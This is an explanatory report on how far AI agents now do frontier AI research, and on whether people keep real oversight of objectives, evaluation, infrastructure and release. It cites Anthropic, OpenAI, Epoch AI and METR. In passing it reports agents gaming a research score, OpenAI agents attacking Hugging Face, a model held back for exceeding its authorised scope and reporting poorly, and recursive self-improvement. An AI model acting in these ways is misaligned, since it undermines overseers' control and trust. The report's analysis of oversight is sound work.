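# Who controls AI development as AI does more of it: objectives, evaluation, infrastructure and release

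## The steps of AI development and what it means to control them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Until recently, people at those companies did nearly all of the work of picking ideas, writing code, monitoring the machines and reading the results. AI agents now do a growing part of this work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a codebase or other agents. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

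In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post published on 6 September 2026 about how its own researchers use agents, OpenAI wrote that people "still set our research priorities". It said people also judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This describes who makes the decisions, but not whether they know enough about the work to decide well. People could keep making these decisions while understanding less of the work behind them. Seeing where they might lose either that authority or that understanding requires some knowledge of what the work involves.

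### How companies make a frontier model

Development starts with pre-training. Engineers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and train it on a very large body of text and other data. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After very many repetitions, the network has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, but is still poor at completing tasks. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This processing capacity, which the industry calls compute, is expensive enough that researchers try most ideas on small models first.

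Reinforcement learning builds on the pretrained model. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a program, another model or a person grades each attempt. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned the better grades, including behaviour that nobody intended to reward. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from this stage. It includes the training of reasoning models, in which a pretrained model learns to work through a problem in text, forming its own chain of thought, before it answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that he and his colleagues at OpenAI got the first results that made them confident they could scale this training in mid-2023.

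Developers evaluate a model both during and after training. Some tests measure ordinary skills, such as mathematics or programming. Others check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or for bad habits, such as misreporting what the model has done. Developers tie some of these tests to a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities they test for and what they must do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches a "High" threshold. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

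A developer's own staff usually work with a model before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, the model stays inside sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available more broadly. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the company may take the review's conclusions to an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and relies more on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls as access widens.

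Internal deployment matters because the employees who use the new model include the people building its successor. This makes development a loop in which people or agents decide what to try, then design, build, run and analyse it, and use the result to make the next model. A model can therefore shape its successor before anyone outside the company has used it.

### Six phases of the work

The stages above follow a single model through its life, but they are a poor guide to who does what because the same kinds of work occur in all of them. A better guide is _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. It lists more than sixty tasks done inside a frontier company and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The three considered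 sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would have appeared several times, and partly because real training does not divide so cleanly. The list is a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch AI notes that it represents the writers' views and not necessarily its own. OpenAI nonetheless used the list in September to classify the work that its researchers give to agents.

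A new training method shows how the phases connect. Suppose a company trains its model on long programming tasks and grades only whether the finished program passes its tests. A researcher suspects that the model would learn faster from grades on the intermediate steps.

In the first phase, decide, a research lead weighs this idea against a dozen others and assigns it two researchers and some of the company's compute. The design phase specifies which small model to train, what to compare it with, and how large an improvement would count as success. The build phase produces the code and data, here a modified training program, a collection of programming tasks and a scorer for the intermediate steps.

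Run is the phase in which the experiment is executed on computers. Epoch AI divides it into monitoring runs and fixing them when they go wrong, maintaining the hardware clusters, and keeping the models that serve users reliable. Running a small experiment can involve little more than starting a program. Large experiments are harder to run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that monitoring them can involve rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

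The next phase is analysis. If the grades went up, the model may have become a better programmer, or it may have learned to write intermediate steps that score well but don't help solve the problem. Someone has to determine which happened before the last phase, communicate, in which a memo goes back to the research lead with a recommendation to try the method at full scale.

The research lead's answer is another first-phase decision, and it costs far more than the original one. Epoch AI gives deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe as an example of a task that requires "taste", meaning judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. Its taxonomy divides such tasks especially finely because people disagree about them. The research lead uses her own taste to decide, but nearly everything she knows about this method has reached her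 through the five phases in between.

### From assistance to autonomy

Epoch AI also estimates how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from AL0 to AL5. The levels describe how humans and AI divide the work.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | "adds nothing" | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional help with "lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups" | The same work as before, in the same way |
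| AL2, assists | Meaningful speed-ups or improvements to parts of the task | "mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| AL3, collaborates | "large chunks under close human direction" | "makes calls and stitches things together" |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task "end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, end to end | "little or no human involvement" |

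AL4 deserves the most attention because an agent at this level does most of the task while a person still supervises it, corrects its course and approves the output. A company can therefore report, without contradiction, that AI leads a large share of its research and that people remain in charge. But the definition of AL4 doesn't specify how closely the person must check the work. An engineer who reads every changed line and reruns the tests is working at AL4, and a colleague who skims a summary and clicks to approve might be too, although the engineer exercises much more control.

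The scale has other limits. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective". The scale also scores tasks one at a time, so the average across the loop could be high even if AI does little on a few tasks, such as choosing the research direction. And the list describes research as people do it now. Agents that have other ways to share findings may not need to write memos. Future systems might also make progress in ways unlike any current human workflow, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the list would not capture that progress.

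### Where the decisions fall

Controlling AI development means making four kinds of decision: what to aim for, how to measure success, who may use which machines, and what to scale or release. Each kind spans more than one phase of development.

Objectives are set mainly in the first phase, but some are set during design. Anthropic reports that in engineering, its staff can now give Claude a goal without having to specify a method. The vaguer the goal, the more of the objective the agent fills in. If the research lead asks only whether step-by-step grades "help", whoever writes the specification decides what "help" means.

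Decisions about evaluation are spread across even more steps. Someone specifies a test during design, writes it during build, executes it during run and interprets the results during analysis. The scorer in the example both trains the model and supplies much of the evidence that the method works. An error in it would distort the model and also make the method look more effective than it is.

Infrastructure decisions mainly concern the run phase. They cover which files, networks and chips an agent can reach, and who can start or stop a job. But dividing scarce compute between projects belongs to the first phase, and writing the software that enforces the limits belongs to the build phase.

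Epoch AI counts the act of deploying a system as part of running things, while the choice to deploy it is a decision that rests on analysis and reports from other people or agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes several such decisions that OpenAI made in the autumn of 2026. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it judged that the model did not stay well enough within its authorised scope or report clearly enough on its work. It also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resumed after cutting their internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

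### Oversight and authority

Whether such decisions are an exercise of control depends on more than a person having made them. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight therefore requires both understanding and control. A researcher who sees what is going wrong in a training run but cannot stop it lacks oversight, and so does an executive who can stop the run but would not know when to. Expert staff and good monitoring tools give a company the capacity for oversight, but it may leave that capacity unused to save money or time, or through negligence. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap".

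By this standard OpenAI's statement of September covers half of the definition. It assigns the control to people and leaves their understanding open.

The same is true of individual decisions. The study of organisations has long distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is actual influence over what the organisation decides. Real authority depends on who holds the relevant information. The research lead with the memo on her desk has formal authority, because she has the right to refuse and her name goes on the approval. But an agent wrote the memo, and agents also wrote the scorer, ran the comparison and chose the charts. She cannot read the code in the hour she has, and she has no second source, so she signs. She would also have signed if the memo had recommended against the method, so most of the real authority lies with whatever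 produced the memo.

Managers approved work they could not check long before there were agents, and delegating to competent staff often works well. She would also be in a much better position if a colleague had repeated the comparison with a separate test, because she would then have her own grounds for refusing.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people doing or directing the work, is at the far end of this development. Anthropic uses the term for a system that does this "fully autonomously", and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that reaching that point is not inevitable. OpenAI said in September that it had reached a more modest goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by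 March 2028, but said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

By the start of December 2026, no leading developer had claimed to have fully achieved recursive self-improvement, though companies had started to use the term more freely. In an interview on 30 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, credited the company's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) makes clear that he was using the term loosely, to mean AI systems helping to develop future models, and that he considered human oversight essential.

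OpenAI's ratings can be misread in a similar way. The company placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes descriptions of the five tests from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In these tests, the model has to find out why past research experiments failed, write faster low-level code for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build a machine-learning model from competition data. These tasks are substantial parts of the development loop, but someone else has set the goal for each one, and the model does not have to decide what is worth working on.

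The "Critical" level above it is closer to the full idea. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), a forum critique, says one marker of this level is a fivefold acceleration in progress from one model generation to the next, sustained for several months. It argues that the marker would trigger too late, that nobody has defined how to measure it, and that OpenAI certifies its own compliance.

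The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes perhaps the most literal case of self-modification so far, reported in a university preprint of November 2026. The researchers gave a freely downloadable model access to its own weights, graded practice problems in mathematics and a workspace without training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the result independently. The researchers call the work a step toward AI that improves itself, and they want a person to approve every model an AI makes this way.

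## How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to measure how much of AI development their agents already handle, and published their figures within two weeks of each other in September 2026. Each company used its own records and different measures. Anthropic rated how far Claude had automated its tasks, while OpenAI measured how many hours its agents ran, how often they succeeded, and how many tokens (fragments of text) they produced.

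### Anthropic's automation index

The R&D Automation Index comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a 17 September post that also covers agent monitoring and compute allocation. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. To build it, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated R&D tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

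Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was fully autonomous (AL5). About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Subtracting one share from the other leaves nearly two thirds of the work at AL3, so a person still closely directed most of the work in August. Some coverage obscured people's role. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that Claude drives more than a quarter of the company's AI R&D without making clear that people still supervise that quarter.

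The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep, but a scale with so few levels can exaggerate a small change. If researchers approved each step of an agent's experiments in February but only the finished results by August, all of those tasks would move from AL3 to AL4, even if the agents had improved only slightly.

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Gaps in the records may also bias the result. A Slack thread is likely to show who ran an experiment, but the decision that it was worth running may have been made in an unrecorded conversation between two researchers. Anthropic wants other companies to publish comparable figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor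 its own.

### A share of work is not a share of decisions

Even an accurate index would not show who decides. Suppose the project from the previous section, in which a company tries grading the intermediate steps of programming tasks, takes 100 hours of work. The research lead spends ten of those hours deciding which method to try, how much compute to give it and, at the end, whether to scale it up. The other 90 go to designing, building, running and analysing the experiment, and writing it up.

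If agents lead all ninety hours and none of the ten, an index weighted by hours would be 90%, although AI has made none of the lead's decisions. The index would be only 10% if an AI system ran the project by picking the method, allocating the compute and ordering the full-scale run, while people did the rest of the work.

The first case is closer to how both companies describe themselves. Even then, the research lead may not have real authority, because the ninety hours include many small decisions, such as which tasks go into the test and which failed run to discard. The index would be 90% whether or not she could check these decisions.

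The tasks here are weighted by time, so deciding gets only ten points because it takes little time. If they were weighted by the compute they commit, the decision to scale up would get far more than ten.

### Agent hours, tokens and interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's post of 6 September describes how much agents are used more than what they are responsible for. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

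eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 workdays into 24.8 agent-hours for each human day. Many agents run at once, including agents that other agents have started, so the figure doesn't mean that one agent did three days of a researcher's work. Nor does running time measure output. Two agents that each spend three hours on the same bug add six hours to the total. A better model that fixed the bug in ten minutes would bring the total down.

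OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's phases. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have increased notably since then. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the tokens.

This seems to support the claim that people still set the priorities, but token counts are a poor measure of importance. An agent might write thousands of lines of code to carry out a one-paragraph plan, while a recommendation to stop a training run takes one sentence. Planning could stay a tiny share of the tokens even if agents did most of it. The growth in monitoring may matter more for control, since much of what people later learn about a run comes from the agent that watched it.

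Other changes at OpenAI affect how knowledge spreads. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance declined in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions moved. Researchers probably get faster answers from agents, but a team that no longer hears about failed experiments has fewer chances to notice that several failed for the same reason.

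To find out whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers had given them, OpenAI had another AI agent classify the outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI approximated by estimating how long each task would take a person. But a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include those that people would also find hardest to judge.

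Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Here too, a Claude model judged the results, but it counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which someone stepped in, so the two rates are not comparable.

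The interventions are the best evidence in OpenAI's post that people still steer the work, because a researcher has to notice a problem before correcting it. A future fall in the intervention rate would be harder to interpret, since the agents might be making fewer mistakes or researchers might be catching fewer of them. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once.

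An outside test also suggests that agents still need people. Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to a report of 17 November listed in its *Our latest work*. Epoch AI does not build frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about work inside the companies that do.

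### AI-written code

The share of code that AI writes is the simplest of these measures and the easiest to read too much into. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it was above 80%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production, and other software automatically generated some of the remainder. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives the share only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of all new code at Google. Because Google's figure covers new code and Anthropic's covers merged production code, the gap between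 the two companies may be smaller or larger than it looks.

The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason, according to a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, is that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value. The post's author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

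Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did not expect the eightfold increase to mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. But if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as their own, though the company says there is no full consensus. Even equally good code could be wordier or do things that nobody needed.

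### What people believe about their own speed

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can badly misjudge such gains.

METR's evidence came from an experiment in early 2025, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI tools. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

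The measured slowdown is out of date, because most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers declined because they did not want to work without AI, so those who took part probably gained less from it. Some ran several agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to measure. METR (2026) concluded in February that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

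The misjudgement is a more lasting problem than the slowdown because companies still rely on surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. By October, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these estimates, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees is not the same as speeding up the company.

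### From faster tasks to faster progress

When only part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. In the 100-hour project, if agents did their ninety hours of work eight times as fast, the total would fall to about 21 hours, a speed-up of 4.7. Even if they did it instantly, the research lead's ten hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed ten.

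Large gains on single tasks are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a whole project. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, but the company warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up. Real projects also involve waiting for experiments to run. If waiting takes up half of a project's time, faster coding can at most double the project's pace.

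Amdahl's law also matters for control. When the project shrinks to 21 hours, the research lead still spends ten hours deciding, but those hours grow from a tenth of the total to nearly half, so they become the obvious place to save time. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

Researchers disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when staff become more productive. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold gain in productivity and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that staff working forty times faster would far more than double the pace, and that a fivefold gain might be enough to double it. On that view, a true fourfold gain in March would already have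 brought Anthropic close to a doubling.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the confidential version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential one. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in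 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review accompanied a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

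Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main calculation, METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's safety documents for two recent models had given ratios of at least 1.5 and then 1.7. METR's estimate was higher than the second because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

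Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on messier work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. This kind of evidence also arrives late, because faster progress becomes visible only after someone has built the better model, as METR (2026) observed in a July note on measuring AI's contribution to research.

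According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for four fifths of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic's earlier claim that AI had not caused a twofold speed-up could therefore still have been true in October, though only just. But the comparison leaves out whatever AI contributed to the old pace, since Anthropic's staff were already using chatbots and coding agents in 2024 and 2025.

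METR's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that doubling the pace of progress requires a fortyfold gain in productivity. If AI has nearly doubled the pace, and the staff's claim of a twelvefold productivity gain is an overestimate, then doubling the pace cannot require a gain as large as fortyfold. Redwood Research's guess of fivefold looks closer.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap", and promised that the company would report its own analysis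 in the coming weeks. METR's conclusion is more credible than a company's own figure because METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and much less from work that AI did entirely by itself. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Even without that change, if two years' progress now takes one year, the people who approve training runs and releases have half as long to understand each advance, unless the company gives them more colleagues or better tools.

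## Who sets the objectives

AI agents can halve the time a project takes while still working towards a goal that a person chose. But an AI company has goals at several levels. Executives choose a strategy, research leads turn it into an agenda, and someone divides the compute among the projects. Each experiment has its own goal. Training also has a goal, which is the behaviour that developers want the model to learn. AI contributes far more at some of these levels than at others.

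### Five levels of objective

AI appears to do least at the level of strategy. Executives and boards decide whether their company should try to build an automated researcher, and how fast. OpenAI is aiming for one, but wrote in a November update that its reporting on the subject "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Strategy also affects the levels below it. Anthropic expected the measurements it published in September to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged. Neither company describes AI as taking part in these decisions, although executives presumably read analyses that agents helped to write.

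People also choose the research agenda, but AI now supplies more of the options. Anthropic says its employees working with highly capable models have produced far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue. A research lead who used to weigh a dozen proposals might now receive a hundred and ask an agent to cut them to five. She would still make the final choice, but the agent would have rejected ninety-five proposals she never read.

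A company has to rank its priorities when it divides its compute, because chips running one project can't run another at the same time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Within AI-driven R&D, safety's share was about 12%. People set this priority, but the 6% is a total across many separate budgets and jobs, so nobody necessarily chose that figure. It is also a poor guide to how much the company values safety, since some safety research takes a lot of people's time but little compute. Anthropic calls both figures conservative estimates, according to Business Today, and a single week may not be typical.

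OpenAI instead measured people's effort. Its documented workweeks on safety and alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, rose by 77% between January and September. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work. Growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people might willingly shift resources from other research to agents.

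Developers describe the behaviour they want from a model in a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Training, however, adjusts the model to earn a higher reward, which is the grade a scorer gives its output. If the specification calls for the model to admit when it is unsure, but the scorer gives a point for each correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", training will encourage the model to guess. Whoever builds the tasks and the scorer therefore sets part of the objective, even if somebody else wrote the specification.

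OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, relays what they told the company about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and on post-training, the stages of training that follow pre-training, attributed all the main ideas to people, though models had helped carry them out. Pre-training researchers had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another was confident of knowing better than Codex which ideas deserve attention, but not that this would last long. Agents working without help succeeded only 29% of the time at building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The researchers were judging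 their own contributions, so they may have given people too much credit.

The remaining level, the goal of a single experiment, is where Anthropic has done most to test how much agents can decide.

### From tasks to goals

Anthropic compares how people delegate to AI with the stages of a career. A new employee fixes a broken export button on request. A more experienced one is told only that the network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out how to investigate. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude already finds its own methods, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose the goal. Mint explains that an AL5 system would be able to identify the problem itself.

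An agent with a broad goal has to set smaller ones along the way. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found a debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two to three days.

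Sub-goals like these are mostly harmless, but some involve a choice the engineer might have wanted to make. An agent asked to stop a crash could repair the cause or switch off the feature that triggers it. If the engineer checks only that the jobs are running again, the agent has decided whether the company keeps the feature.

Cheap AI labour also changes which goals are worth setting. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work. Anthropic cites it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so no one had to reassign it from a human team.

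A person can also define a goal so tightly that the model only has to find the method. In the speed test mentioned earlier, where Claude's speedup rose from about threefold to about 52-fold, the model has to make a training program run as fast as possible while the program still passes the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

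These multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the comparisons between models and with a person are more useful. Claude became far better at speeding up the code, but in every round people chose speed as the objective and decided which checks the code had to pass.

### The weak-to-strong project

Agents had much more freedom in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them an open problem in alignment research: how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. The weak model labels the training data, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up better than the weak one and almost as good as if the labels had been correct. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI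 systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers scored each method by the share of this gap that it recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The "ceiling" is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student that was right 70% of the time would have recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

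Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings and code with each other. Anthropic described setting the direction as the only meaningful human role.

People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the scoring rubric. They deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. They also gave each agent a different, intentionally vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that inspect a model's internal workings.

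Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the vague starting points people gave the agents made a large difference. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers. More detailed guidance made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a workflow, the agents could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it. In preliminary tests, a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to much worse results.

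The contest between the agents and the two researchers was uneven. The researchers had far fewer working hours and were tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Some agents gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the cases they caught.

The agents' methods transferred only partly to other data. The best one, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their set-up was partly responsible, since they had tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents'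 most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production.

The researchers also concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. The agents' objective was to achieve a high score on two small models, whereas the researchers wanted a method that would help to supervise powerful ones. The scoring rubric included only the agents' objective, and people had to run a separate test to find out how well it matched the researchers' objective.

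### Whether agents need a researcher's direction

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner directly tested whether agents do better when a person picks their starting idea (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt.

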